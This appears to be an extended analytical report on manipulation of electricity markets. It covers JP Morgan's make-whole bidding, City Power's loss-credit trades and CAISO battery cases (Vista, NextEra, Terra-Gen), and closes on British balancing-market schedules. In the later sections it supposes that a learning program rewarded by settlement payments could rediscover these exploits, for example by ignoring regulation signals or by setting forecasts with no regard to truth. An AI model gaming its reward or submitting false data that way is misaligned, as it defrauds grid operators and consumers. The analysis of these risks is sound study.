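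JP Morgan then avoided producing most of the energy by offering, in the real-time market, to buy back its day-ahead sales at about 120 percent of the day-ahead price. This was usually just high enough for CAISO to accept, and the plant then ran at its minimum. CAISO's make-whole formula included a factor that ranged from 0, if a plant had produced none of the additional energy, to 1, if it had produced all of it. A factor of zero largely cancelled the effect of the −$30 bids, which would otherwise have reduced the payment. It also let JP Morgan collect its full price for the minimum output in addition to the market revenue for the same energy.

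FERC gives the accounts of one Huntington Beach unit for 22 September 2010:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead market revenue | $143,930 |
| Cost of buying energy back in real time | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

If CAISO had deducted the day's net market revenue of $71,962 from the make-whole payment, the payment would have fallen to $88,025 and the profit to $53,420, assuming the payment consisted only of the price for minimum output. The remaining profit came from the freedom to ask for twice the plant's cost, so correcting the deduction alone would still have left the strategy profitable that day.

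From September to early March the two units earned $21.9 million from the market, spent $29.5 million on gas and other operating costs, and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments. In October 2010 the traders sent senior colleagues a "blue sky" projection that similar bids and awards across the California plants could earn between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by 2018, after rent. When CAISO's market monitor asked about the bids the following spring, the traders replied that they wanted CAISO to select the plants and to respond to the real-time market, but didn't mention the make-whole payments.

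### One variant after another

CAISO asked FERC to change the rule on 25 March 2011. By 1 April, JP Morgan was using a different strategy, which relied on CAISO's software handling one day's bids at a time. The traders bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and won large awards. They then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day. A steam plant can't shut down instantly, so CAISO had to keep buying its output while it slowed, paying $999 for energy with a market price of about $12. By 18 June, the bank had received about $26 million in make-whole payments while using this strategy. Adding its other revenue and subtracting operating costs gives a profit of roughly $20 million before rent.

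FERC investigated 12 strategies in all, including some in the market run by MISO, the Midwest's operator. These are six of the others:

| Date | Operator | JP Morgan's bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2010 | MISO | After winning the last four hours of a day, it raised the plant's minimum run time from 4 to 20 hours and most of the next day's prices to $1,000. | The software would have kept the plant on for 16 more hours, at a cost to MISO of about $2.5 million, but a member of staff intervened. |
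| January 2011 | CAISO | It accepted any price in every third hour and asked for $73 to $98 in between. | The plants could not change output fast enough to stop, so CAISO paid the higher prices. |
| January–March 2011 | CAISO | It accepted any price for downward regulation and asked for $60 to $88 for energy. | Regulation required the plants to run well above their minimum, so CAISO had to buy the energy too. |
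| February 2011 | MISO | It alternated between about $10 and as much as $178 from hour to hour. | MISO's software blocked the make-whole payment, and JP Morgan lost $139,000 in a day. |
| April 2011 | CAISO | It sold ancillary services for $1 and then asked for $999 for real-time energy. | The software turned the plants down too far to provide the services, and dispatchers paid $999 to bring them back up. |
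| March–November 2012 | CAISO | For plants with a 24-hour minimum run time, it bid −$30 for the last three hours of a day and high prices for the next. | CAISO often ran the plants for another 21 hours at twice their estimated cost. |

Most of these strategies relied on a physical limit, such as a minimum run time, that forced the operator to take energy it would not have chosen on price. The rules then required the operator to pay the seller's own price for that energy. Blocking one bidding pattern left the others available. CAISO and MISO made four emergency requests for rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and CAISO made a fifth request for a quick decision. JP Morgan began ten of the strategies after FERC's investigation started.

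The traders worked largely by trial and error. Each day they received a report on what the operator had bought and at what price. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the traders could usually predict the operator's response by testing bids. A reinforcement learning program could run the same kind of search, with the settlement payment as its reward. The failed experiment in February 2011 cost the bank $139,000, much less than the successful ones earned.

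According to the enforcement staff, JP Morgan committed fraud because its bids "falsely appeared economic" to the operators' software and brought the operators no benefit beyond routine energy. The bids also displaced other plants and altered prices. The JD Supra legal commentary *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* pointed out that the bids nonetheless appeared consistent with CAISO's rules and used entirely objective formulas. FERC answered that conduct can be manipulative without breaking a specific market rule.

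The 20-hour minimum run time is a clearer violation and counts here as false reporting. The plant's real minimum was four hours, and the bank's own compliance staff had warned in an email that the longer figure broke MISO's rules. Most of the other strategies exploited a rule with bids inside the permitted limits. The seller also had some market power when dispatchers paid $999 to bring back the plant, because they needed it and could not easily replace it at short notice.

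JP Morgan settled in July 2013, paying a $285 million penalty and returning $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to CAISO for the benefit of its customers. CAISO had meanwhile found another way to recover money, one that didn't require proving what a trader intended. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes how the operator discovered a flaw in its make-whole formula in 2011, which certain bidding practices had made worse. CAISO recalculated past payments with a corrected formula and expected to recover $52 million.

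### City Power and the credit for line losses

PJM allows traders to bet on electricity prices without producing or using any electricity. One such bet, an up-to congestion trade, is on the price gap between two places. The trader pays the day-ahead gap and receives the real-time gap. In an example from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), a trader chooses 100 megawatts and makes $1,500 when the gap widens from $30 day-ahead to $45 in real time. These trades can help the market by bringing day-ahead prices closer to real-time prices.

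In 2010 they could also earn a credit that had nothing to do with the price gap. Transmission lines lose some energy as heat, and PJM charged for this loss at its marginal cost, which is higher than its average cost. PJM therefore collected more than the losses cost, and each hour it returned the surplus in proportion to volume:

credit = surplus × trader's eligible megawatts ÷ everyone's eligible megawatts.

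An up-to congestion trade was eligible for the credit if the trader had paid to reserve transmission. In 2008, FERC had refused the credit to other virtual traders, partly out of concern that they would "conduct trades simply to receive a larger credit". It made an exception for up-to congestion traders because they paid transmission charges and so contributed to the fixed costs of the grid.

City Power Marketing, a trading firm in Florida, had specialised in predicting price gaps. In June 2010 its founder, Stephen Tsingas, noticed that other traders were reserving unusually large amounts of transmission at peak hours, when the credit was highest. On 3 July he worked out that they might be betting on the gap from A to B and placing an equal bet from B to A. The two bets would cancel out, but PJM would count both volumes towards the credit. His partner called the idea "dirty dirty" in an instant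 message, but guessed that it was legal.

The firm tried three versions that month. The first was the round trip from A to B and back. The second used two pricing points that PJM had defined to have identical prices, so a single bet could neither win nor lose. The third used two points with slightly different prices, which Tsingas had found with a program that searched for the smallest price movements. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) sets out the results:

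| Trades | Gain from price gap | Transaction costs | Credit | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trips | None in nearly every hour | $278,482 | $734,212 | $455,730 |
| Identical prices | $0 | $64,496 | $170,897 | $106,401 |
| Nearly identical prices | $100,642 | $532,060 | $1,147,645 | $716,227 |

The best evidence of City Power's purpose is that it paid for transmission it could have reserved for free by naming a delivery point in MISO's territory. Free reservations did not qualify for the credit, but a trader interested only in the price gap would have had no reason to pay. When City Power traded the third path earlier in the year, it mostly used free transmission and averaged 211 megawatts an hour. In July it paid for transmission and traded 13 times as much.

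FERC also relied on the firm's messages. The partners moved from the second version to the third after one of them worried that PJM's market monitor would object, and they discussed trading in smaller blocks to stay "below the radar". Because the surplus was fixed, the partners' share came from other participants. PJM calculated that two of those participants had each lost more than $200,000.

City Power replied that it had not lied and that other traders could see what it was doing. FERC argued that the trades were deceptive because they looked like ordinary bets on a price gap. That is a demanding standard of honesty in a market where traders were paid by volume regardless of their reasons. The messages about avoiding attention support the finding of deception more strongly than the form of the trades does.

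The firm also argued that the round trips had a commercial purpose, because PJM might accept only one of the two bets and the remaining one could make a large profit. FERC's staff found that PJM had accepted both 99 percent of the time. When one bet failed for three hours on 6 July, City Power lost $47,000 and never used that path again, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of hoping for failures.

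City Power's best argument was that the rule permitted the trades. FERC had foreseen in 2008 that traders might chase the credit, and had then approved a tariff that paid it to them. The firm said traders were entitled to consider every expected charge and credit, as well as the price gap. FERC answered that approving the credit did not mean approving trades made only to collect it, and that its safe harbour covered only conduct explicitly contemplated in its rules. It also classed the round trips as wash trades (prearranged trades that cancel each other out), which it had prohibited for years. That answers the complaint about fair notice well for the round trips, but is less persuasive for the third version, which ran in one direction and carried a small price risk.

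FERC ordered City Power to pay a $14 million penalty and Tsingas to pay $1 million, in addition to returning the profit. It also found that the firm had misled investigators about the existence of the instant messages. City Power did not pay, and FERC sued. In August 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage it had to assume that FERC's version of the facts was true. The court also treated the dispute as an ordinary civil case, in which City Power could gather its own evidence.

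The case ended in a settlement, without a trial. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2017), City Power agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. Tsingas agreed to return $1.3 million, pay a penalty of $1.42 million and stay out of trading in FERC's markets for three years. Neither admitted nor denied the violations. By September 2010, almost seven years before the settlement, PJM had proposed a rule to stop such trades, with the support of a group of traders that included City Power.

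Other traders had used the same credit. Steptoe's *Court Allows FERC Market Manipulation Claim to Proceed* reports that a federal judge in Ohio refused to dismiss FERC's case against Coaltrain Energy, in which FERC sought $42 million in penalties. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Court Upholds FERC's Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule*, the court was the second federal district court to accept FERC's broad view of its authority in these cases. This decision, too, assumed that FERC's alleged facts were true. Mondaq's *Powhatan Update* reports that in a third case, the trader Houlian Chen and two of his funds settled in October 2021 by returning $600,000, without paying a penalty and without admitting or denying the violations. The settlement left a fund called Powhatan as the only remaining defendant.

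### Accepting a loss to earn more elsewhere

JP Morgan and City Power both accepted a loss in the market to trigger a larger payment outside it. In each case the payment depended on a quantity that the trader could control. In simple terms,

profit = quantity × (payment per unit − loss per unit).

If the payment per unit is larger than the loss per unit, the trader gains by increasing the quantity. JP Morgan did this by running more plants for more hours, and City Power did it by trading more megawatts. Each additional megawatt City Power traded reduced the credit per megawatt, because everyone shared the same surplus.

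Competition between traders exploiting a rule can eliminate their profit without repairing the harm. Suppose, for example, that the surplus is $10,000 an hour, other participants have 10,000 eligible megawatts, and a round trip costs $0.60 per megawatt. A trader who adds 2,000 megawatts receives $1,667 and pays $1,200, for a profit of $467. Other traders will copy the idea until total volume reaches about 16,700 megawatts, when the credit falls to $0.60 per megawatt and the profit disappears. By then the traders are taking about $4,000 an hour of the surplus from the original participants and spending all of it on transmission that nobody needs. Tsingas complained at the time that traders reserving huge volumes were making the game harder.

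The quantity can also be a baseline, much like the expected path in Australia's frequency payments. Under a programme in New England, large electricity users earned money for reducing consumption below their normal level. Suppose a factory that normally uses 10 megawatts raises its consumption to 15 while the operator measures its baseline. It can then return to 10 and collect payment for a reduction of 5. The factory first has to pay for the extra electricity, but it recovers that cost if the payments last long enough. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation*, a list of enforcement actions, includes a settlement with Rumford Paper Company over an inflated baseline. The company paid $10 million in penalties and returned $2.8 million.

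Traders have also accepted losses in one product to change a price that determines the value of another. The profit is then

profit = price change × size of the other position − loss on the trades.

A trader who loses $200 on energy trades that raise a price by $1 has a net gain of $800 if they also hold a financial contract on 1,000 megawatt-hours at that price. Constellation Energy Commodities Group paid $135 million in penalties and returned $110 million in 2012 to settle allegations of this kind. Louis Dreyfus Energy Services settled in 2014 over virtual trades that had allegedly increased the value of its transmission rights. In *FERC v. Vitol, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to dismiss a case in which FERC had found that Vitol manipulated power prices to reduce its losses on a congestion product. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025)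 describes a more recent use of the tactic in the gas market, where Green Plains sold gas at a loss or negligible profit in 2023 to benefit its financial positions.

These schemes depended on the trader's ability to move a price, which makes them closer to the use of market power than City Power's was. City Power needed no influence over prices, so even a very small trader could have collected the credit. A learning program trained on fixed historical prices, as the Belgian battery's was, could at most learn City Power's tactic, because its actions could not change those prices.

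A company can lose money on one product without manipulating the market. Companies often accept losses on a hedge, and a plant may run through an unprofitable night because restarting it would cost more. Investigators in the enforcement cases therefore had to show that the loss made sense only because of the other payment. This was easier to show for City Power because it chose to pay for something it could have had for free.

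### What the settlements establish

In its settlement, JP Morgan admitted the facts about its bids, the operators' awards and the payments, so the accounts for 22 September 2010 are reliable. It neither admitted nor denied that it had committed fraud, and FERC's enforcement staff drew the conclusions about its intentions and its effect on market prices. The facts City Power agreed to in its settlement are mostly a history of the proceedings, so the account of its scheme depends on FERC's 2015 findings, the trading data and the instant messages.

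Settlement amounts also depend on bargaining. A firm may settle because it expects to lose or because a long case would cost more than the settlement, and FERC may accept less when its own position is uncertain. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) describes a gas manipulation case, pending since 2016, that settled in January 2025. A Supreme Court decision in 2024 had strengthened the company's argument that FERC could not constitutionally pursue it before an administrative law judge. A small settlement may therefore result more from FERC's legal position than from a lack of evidence of manipulation.

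Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how common exploitation is. PJM noticed City Power after another market participant complained about unusual transmission reservations, and market monitors noticed JP Morgan's bids because they produced large make-whole payments. A scheme that earned less per day and left no messages might never have reached FERC.

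## California battery cases: Vista, NextEra and Terra-Gen

Battery capacity in CAISO's markets grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to more than 10,000 in October 2024, including 3,500 in a real-time market that CAISO runs for other western utilities. The batteries came under payment rules that CAISO had written mainly for plants that burn fuel, including bid cost recovery, the make-whole payment that JP Morgan had exploited with its gas plants. In 2024 and 2026 FERC settled three cases in which owners of Californian batteries had sold ancillary services and then failed to provide them as sold. One owner had submitted wrong forecasts, another had not updated its software, and the third had withdrawn its batteries when prices were high.

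### How stored energy limits what a battery can sell

A battery provides upward regulation by discharging and downward regulation by charging, so an empty battery can't provide the first and a full one can't provide the second. CAISO requires a seller to be able to sustain its award for 60 minutes when CAISO buys regulation the day before, and for 30 minutes in real time. Its real-time software enforces the shorter requirement with what CAISO calls the ancillary service state of charge constraint:

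minimum charge + ½ × upward awards ≤ state of charge ≤ maximum charge − ½ × regulation-down award.

Charge is measured in megawatt-hours and awards in megawatts. Upward awards include upward regulation, spinning reserve and non-spinning reserve. In an example from CAISO (2022), a 400 megawatt-hour battery has sold 100 megawatts of regulation down, so it must hold no more than 350 megawatt-hours. If it holds more, the software instructs it to discharge.

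Without the constraint, a battery could be paid for spare storage capacity it didn't have. But the constraint can force CAISO to buy energy from a battery whose bid is far above the market price.

### Vista's midnight forecasts

Vista Energy Storage owns a 40-megawatt, 40-megawatt-hour battery, which can fully charge or discharge in an hour. In August 2024 FERC approved a settlement over Vista's bids on 33 days in the summer of 2022.

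Bids for the following day were due at 10 a.m. An owner could include a forecast of the battery's charge at midnight, 14 hours later, and CAISO's software used the forecast to decide how much regulation the battery could sell. FERC gives the figures for a battery with an upper limit of 38 megawatt-hours that stores 85 percent of the energy it takes in. To sell 40 megawatts of regulation down for an hour, this battery could start with no more than

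38 − (40 × 1 × 0.85) = 4 megawatt-hours.

If it started with 20 megawatt-hours, it would have room for only about 21 megawatts of regulation down.

On each of the 33 days, Vista forecast a midnight charge of 4 megawatt-hours or less. It had already sold at least 36 megawatts of regulation up for the last hour before midnight, and the constraint would keep enough energy in the battery to supply it, so the battery would reach midnight with about 20 megawatt-hours. Vista agreed in the settlement that it knew or should have known this. It also agreed that a forecast of 20 megawatt-hours would not have won its awards of 40 megawatts of regulation down in the first hour after midnight and for several hours after that.

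The battery thus began each of those days half full and had to charge on request. For a 40 megawatt regulation-down award, the constraint set an upper limit of 20 megawatt-hours. When the regulation signal charged the battery, the market software often had to discharge it again. CAISO paid the higher of the market price and Vista's own bid for the discharged energy, and bid cost recovery covered the difference.

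Suppose that in one hour the regulation signal puts 10 megawatt-hours into a battery and the constraint takes 10 out. The market price is $60 and the owner's bid is $900. Ignoring energy losses, the owner pays $600 for the charging and receives $600 for the discharging, and bid cost recovery adds $8,400. The battery ends the hour with the same charge as before, and almost all of the money comes from a bid that no buyer would have accepted on price. (CAISO calculates the payment over a whole day, so profits in other hours would reduce it.)

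Vista received about $1,485,000 in bid cost recovery because of these awards, or $45,000 for each of the 33 days. The awards themselves brought in about $185,000, or $5,600 a day. Vista agreed to return the full $1,670,000 and pay a $1 million penalty. It accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Vista had broken a CAISO rule on expected conduct, which required sellers to bid only what they could reasonably expect to deliver, given what they knew or should have known. The order makes no finding of manipulation, and the staff did not need to show that Vista had planned to collect bid cost recovery. An inaccurate forecast counts here as false reporting if the sender knows it is wrong, but because the rule also covers what sellers should have known, Vista may just have been careless. Either way, CAISO's software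 accepted a forecast that conflicted with an award CAISO had already made.

### Repairing the payment rule

Vista's forecasts made the payments larger, but other batteries could collect them without submitting false data. A battery that sold regulation down for many hours in a row would fill up, reach the constraint's upper limit and have to discharge. If its owner had bid close to the $1,000 cap, bid cost recovery made up the difference between the bid and the market price. CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Prevent Unwarranted Bid Cost Recovery Payments to Storage Resources* (2022) reports that some batteries each received between $100,000 and $240,000 in a single day in March 2022. CAISO's market monitor estimated that batteries received $8 million in this way from January to August, out of $13.8 million in real-time bid cost recovery for storage. Vista received less than a fifth of the $8 million.

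Owners had an ordinary reason to bid near the cap, which was to reduce wear on their batteries. A bid that high keeps a battery from selling energy in most hours but still lets it earn money from regulation. The monitor told CAISO that the conduct it had seen did not appear designed to exploit the rules. An owner trying to protect its battery could therefore have discovered the payments by accident, then learned their value from its settlement statements.

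On 19 September 2022 CAISO asked FERC to end bid cost recovery for any interval in which the constraint makes a battery charge or discharge. CAISO had not consulted market participants first, because that would have told them how to obtain the payments while the rule was still in force. The filing explained the method, so CAISO asked for the change to take effect the next day. By then six months had passed since the monitor noticed the payments, and Vista's 33 days fell within those six months.

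Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, agreed there was a problem but objected to the remedy. It argued that owners can't predict how much energy a regulation signal will put into a battery, so they can't tell when the constraint will apply. It wanted CAISO to keep the payment but base it on the default energy bid, which is CAISO's estimate of a battery's costs. CAISO replied that owners choose how much regulation to sell and for how long, and that many batteries provided regulation without triggering the constraint. Owners could also include the expected cost of recharging and discharging in their regulation bids.

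FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2022) approved CAISO's version without comparing it to the utility's alternative, because FERC only had to decide whether the proposal was reasonable. The alternative would also have removed most of the excess. With a default bid of $70 in the example above, it would have reduced the payment from $8,400 to $100. CAISO's version reduced the payment to zero, so the battery received only the market price.

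The repair removed only some of the reasons to submit a low forecast. A battery could still win a larger regulation-down award by understating its charge, and the constraint would still discharge it when necessary. In Vista's case, the awards were worth 11 percent of what it had received, before subtracting any loss on the energy. The rule against bidding what a seller can't expect to deliver is therefore still needed.

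### Paying batteries that arrive empty

In its comments on the 2022 repair, the monitor had warned that bid cost recovery could also arise when a battery's real-time charge differed from the day-ahead plan. This turned out to be the larger problem. Suppose a battery sells 10 megawatt-hours the day before for 7 p.m. at $80 each, but is empty when the hour comes. The real-time market makes it buy the energy back at the current price of $200, which costs $2,000. CAISO's formula treated the battery's own bid as the cost it had avoided by not discharging, so that, leaving aside the rest of the day,

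payment = (real-time price − battery's bid) × energy bought back.

With a bid of $70, the payment is $1,300. If the owner expects the battery to be empty and lowers the bid to zero, the payment rises to $2,000. An owner could also cause the shortage by bidding low earlier in the evening, so that the battery sold its energy before the hour it had promised to supply. Unlike a gas plant without fuel, a battery without charge could claim bid cost recovery.

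According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025), batteries received about $58 million in bid cost recovery between January 2022 and September 2024. This was around 8 percent of all such payments, although batteries provided only 1.7 percent of the energy. This time CAISO consulted market participants. The process began on 27 June 2024, according to CAISO's *Storage bid cost recovery and default energy bids enhancements* (2024), and the new rule took effect on 1 December.

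The rule limits how far a battery's bid can affect the payment. When the battery supplies less than planned, CAISO now uses

cost = max(bid, min(day-ahead price, default energy bid, real-time price)).

When the battery supplies more than planned, the formula works the other way:

cost = min(bid, max(day-ahead price, default energy bid, real-time price)).

With a default energy bid of $70, the owner in the example no longer gains by lowering the bid to zero, because the first formula replaces the zero with $70 and the payment stays at $1,300. But the owner still receives $800 for the day-ahead sale and $1,300 in bid cost recovery, and pays $2,000 to buy the energy back, for a profit of $100 without delivering any energy. Without bid cost recovery, the owner would have lost $1,200 and so would have had good reason to keep the battery charged.

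At the time, the monitor told FERC that the payments still protected batteries from the cost of being empty when prices were high, and that concerns about gaming remained. It did not oppose the change as a temporary measure, and FERC accepted the rule as "a reasonable first step".

The monitor has kept pressing for fuller reform. In an update from the monitor's office, Hildebrandt (2025) asked CAISO to give it high priority. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Updated Discussion and Issue Paper* (2026) still listed it among the top priorities in January. CAISO's *Straw Proposal Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), published in July, proposes to improve default energy bids first and then redesign the make-whole payments, with a draft final proposal due by the end of 2026.

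### NextEra's outdated controllers

Two days after the Vista order, FERC approved a settlement with seven subsidiaries of the energy company NextEra. The subsidiaries ran solar farms and batteries that shared grid connections. At the McCoy site, for example, a 250 megawatt solar farm and a 230 megawatt battery shared a connection limited to 250 megawatts. When their combined output approached the limit, one of them had to reduce its output.

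Until December 2021, CAISO allowed a solar plant's battery to reduce its output when the sun was stronger than expected. It then prohibited this whenever the battery was providing ancillary services. NextEra was unaware of the change and did not update its software, so the industrial controllers at its plants kept cutting the batteries' output.

Suppose CAISO instructs McCoy's battery to discharge at 40 megawatts while the solar farm is producing 240, which puts the site 30 megawatts over its limit. To bring the total down to 250, the old software would cut the battery to 10 megawatts, while the new rule would require the solar farm to drop to 210. Under the old software, a battery that CAISO was relying on for regulation or reserve would fall 30 megawatts short of its instruction. The owner would also keep 2.5 megawatt-hours in the battery every five minutes and could sell that energy later.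 The solar energy lost when the farm reduces its output can't be stored for later sale.

Between January 2022 and September 2023, NextEra's batteries deviated from their instructions in 3,835 five-minute intervals (about 320 hours) while holding ancillary service awards. The companies earned $381,724 from solar output that they should have curtailed, or roughly $100 per interval. They returned that money, paid a $105,000 penalty and admitted the violations. NextEra has since corrected the software.

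The pattern of the failures supports NextEra's explanation. The controllers did what the rules had allowed before December 2021, and did so when the shared connection was nearly full. Nothing in FERC's account suggests that the software checked whether the market price made it worthwhile to depart from instructions. If the company had been pursuing a strategy, one would expect the batteries to depart more often when doing so was profitable, or to start doing so after a change in prices or payments.

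The controllers followed a specification that was correct when NextEra's engineers wrote it, but CAISO had since changed the rule and the software had stayed the same. This differs from the flawed payment rules in the Vista case and from a training reward that omits a penalty. A program trained on records from before the change could make the same mistake. Such an error is easier to overlook when it earns money. If the software had cost NextEra $100 per interval, its staff would have had more reason to investigate, though the sum might still have been too small to notice across several large plants.

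### Terra-Gen's decision to leave

Terra-Gen owned two sites in Kern County, Mojave 89 and Mojave 90, which combined wind farms with batteries. Utility Dive gives their size as 58 megawatts of wind and 65 megawatts of batteries. Terra-Gen sold regulation down from the sites in CAISO's day-ahead market. The awards required Terra-Gen to keep the batteries under automatic generation control and to pay the real-time price for the energy that charged them.

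That arrangement suits the owner at noon, when power is often cheap, but is expensive during a price spike. FERC investigated whether Terra-Gen had selectively avoided its regulation-down awards between July 2020 and April 2022 by disconnecting from automatic generation control, claiming unjustified outages, or both. *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value*, an account of the settlement by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that Terra-Gen was charged for not following the signal but still did better than if it had followed it.

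Leaving is profitable when

energy charged × (real-time price − later value) > award payment lost + non-delivery charges.

The later value is what the owner can expect to earn from each megawatt-hour it buys, after energy losses. Suppose a battery has sold 50 megawatts of regulation down for an hour at $10 per megawatt, for an award of $500. The signal would make it buy 20 megawatt-hours, each worth $60 later. If it leaves, it loses the award and pays $700 in charges.

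| Real-time price | Result if the battery stays | Result if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | +$900 | −$700 |
| $80 | +$100 | −$700 |
| $120 | −$700 | −$700 |
| $400 | −$6,300 | −$700 |

The break-even price is 60 + (500 + 700) ÷ 20, or $120. Above that, each $1 increase in the price adds $20 to the advantage of leaving the market, because charging costs more while the cost of leaving stays the same. To keep the battery in the market at $400, the non-delivery charges would have to be at least $6,300. A fixed charge that is high enough on an ordinary day can therefore be too low in the hours when prices are highest.

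Leaving selectively also gives a seller an advantage over honest competitors. Suppose the price is $400 in five of 100 hours and $60 in the rest. A battery that always stays needs $340 an hour from its awards to cover the five bad hours, or $6.80 per megawatt, while one that leaves in those hours needs only about $37 for each hour it serves, or 74 cents per megawatt. The second battery can underbid the first every day, and CAISO will then be short of regulation in the five high-priced hours, when the first would have stayed.

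Utility Dive reports that Terra-Gen earned $681,007 in the 262 hours when it used the scheme, or about $2,600 an hour. The company did not claim outages or leave automatic control when CAISO wanted the batteries to sell power. A technical fault would be unlikely to affect charging at high prices but not discharging.

An email also provided direct evidence of a plan. According to McGuireWoods, the settlement quotes Terra-Gen's vice president of origination as writing that if CAISO signalled the battery to regulate down during high prices, "we will leave the market". The email described the cost as a small portion of lost revenue, which is the right-hand side of the condition above. Utility Dive reports that the vice president, whom Terra-Gen later dismissed, had devised and overseen the scheme.

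Under a 2021 settlement about one of its wind farms, Terra-Gen had to report any violations it knew of to FERC. CAISO's monitor asked about the regulation-down awards roughly three months before a report was due in September 2022. Before the report went out, the vice president wrote to colleagues, including senior executives, that "we did violate the tariff", but the report didn't mention the matter. After FERC's staff ordered the company to preserve documents, Terra-Gen sent an amended report saying it had learned of the monitor's inquiry after the first one. The staff found that statement misleading.

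In April 2026 FERC approved a settlement requiring Terra-Gen to pay a $4.95 million penalty and return $681,007 plus interest. Terra-Gen admitted violating CAISO's tariff and FERC's duty of candour, but neither admitted nor denied the remaining allegation, market manipulation. There is little doubt that it failed to provide regulation it had sold, but FERC has not had to prove that this was fraud.

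NextEra's batteries were out of compliance for more hours than Terra-Gen's, but its penalty was smaller, at $105,000. McGuireWoods sees the Terra-Gen case as a sign that FERC's staff treat deliberate conduct more seriously. Terra-Gen had also misled FERC and earned more from its violations, so the difference in penalties doesn't show how much intent alone mattered.

### What a learning program could find

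FERC did not attribute the conduct in any of these cases to a learning algorithm. A Terra-Gen executive planned the company's withdrawals, and NextEra's controllers followed fixed rules. FERC did not explain in its order how Vista produced its forecasts, though the settlement required more compliance training for Vista's trading staff.

Terra-Gen's strategy would be the easiest of the three for a profit-maximising program to discover. The program would need to observe the price and the award, and be able to ignore the regulation signal. In the invented example, at a price of $400, it would lose $6,300 by staying in the market and $700 by leaving. It could learn this difference from a few trials because it would see the result of each choice within the hour. It would also learn to stay when CAISO asked it to discharge at high prices, because doing so is profitable. The selective pattern that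 helped to show intent at Terra-Gen could therefore appear in a program whose developers had never considered leaving the market and had written no emails about it.

Vista's bids would be harder for a learning program to find. The program would have to control the midnight forecast as well as the energy bid, and the money would arrive the following day. Most of the profit came from combining a low forecast with a high bid, but the low forecast also increased the award by itself, so a program could discover the two parts separately. Its simulator would have to reproduce the state-of-charge constraint and the old bid cost recovery formula. The program would adjust the forecast like any other number, with no requirement that it be true. Developers could prevent this by keeping the forecast out of the program's control and calculating it from the battery's existing commitments.

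NextEra wasn't seeking profit when it made its error, so there was no strategy for a program to rediscover. A program controlling both the solar farm and the battery might still learn the same behaviour if its reward included the extra solar revenue but no penalty for disobeying CAISO's instructions, because stored energy can be sold later while curtailed solar energy is lost.

Penalties can come years after the conduct, so developers would have to add expected penalties to the reward themselves, as with the Belgian battery's risk of exclusion from the market. Terra-Gen began avoiding its awards in July 2020, and FERC approved the penalty in April 2026. If a program had been trained on the settlement payments from those years, its reward would have included the savings from avoiding awards and the small charges for non-delivery, but not the $4.95 million penalty.

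## Balancing market cases in Britain, Germany and Australia

The Californian battery owners collected much of their money through formulas that CAISO wrote. In Britain's balancing mechanism, the operator pays each seller its asking price, so the largest profits go to sellers the operator can't do without. Germany's difficulties in 2019 came from an imbalance price that could be too low. In Australia, a battery received payments for standing ready when it could not fully respond.

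### Switching off before the evening peak

British generators tell NESO how much they expect each unit to produce. This schedule, called a physical notification, becomes final an hour before delivery. Generators also submit an offer price for producing more and a bid price for producing less, along with technical limits such as a unit's lowest stable output and the time it must stay off after a shutdown.

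Suppose a gas plant has a lowest stable output of 200 megawatts, must stay off for six hours after stopping, and costs £80 per megawatt-hour to run. At 10 a.m. its owner changes the schedule so that the plant stops at noon. NESO needs the plant from 5 p.m. to 7 p.m., but it couldn't restart before 6 p.m., so NESO has to pay it to keep running all afternoon.

From 1 p.m. to 1.30 p.m. the plant produces 100 megawatt-hours. If its offer is £2,000 per megawatt-hour, NESO pays £200,000 for energy that cost £8,000 to produce and that other plants might have supplied for £10,000. The ten half-hours before 5 p.m. cost £2 million, although power is plentiful at lunchtime. If the owner also reports a lowest stable output of 260 megawatts, each half-hour costs another £60,000.

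The owner has lied in the schedule if they intended to run the plant in the evening even without the payment. If the plant would otherwise have shut down, the schedule is true, and the owner is using market power that comes from the plant's inflexibility.

### InterGen's false schedules

InterGen, which owned the Coryton, Rocksavage and Spalding gas plants, filed false schedules on four days in October and November 2016. *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020), from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes the routine. Between 7 a.m. and 11.30 a.m., traders usually sent a schedule showing that a plant would produce nothing from noon, which they called "pulling the PN". The grid operator paid the plant to keep running at its minimum level so that it would be available for the evening peak. Between 1.30 p.m. and 3.30 p.m., generally once they had secured that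 payment, the traders sent a new schedule showing that the plant would run through the evening.

The plants' existing contracts showed that the first schedule was false. InterGen had already sold power for the evening and had not bought enough elsewhere to cover those sales. Ofgem found that InterGen's staff knew, or ought to have known, that prices that day were too high to buy the rest, so the plants would have to run. On several occasions the traders also raised the reported minimum output without a technical reason, which forced the operator to buy more.

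InterGen admitted market manipulation. It agreed to pay £12,791,000 in restitution, about £3.2 million for each of the four days, and a penalty of £24.5 million. Ofgem had reduced the penalty from £35 million because the company settled early.

Other generators had also submitted inaccurate limits. Ofgem found that the Carrington gas plant, directed by the trading company IGT, regularly overstated its minimum output between March 2019 and September 2020, and sometimes its minimum running time as well. The two companies admitted an inadvertent breach and agreed to pay £6 million. Ofgem's *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million* announced another £6 million settlement under the same regulations, and cited the InterGen decision as establishing that inaccurate plant data could amount to manipulation. Carrington's conduct continued for about six months after the InterGen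 decision.

### The Inflexible Offers Licence Condition

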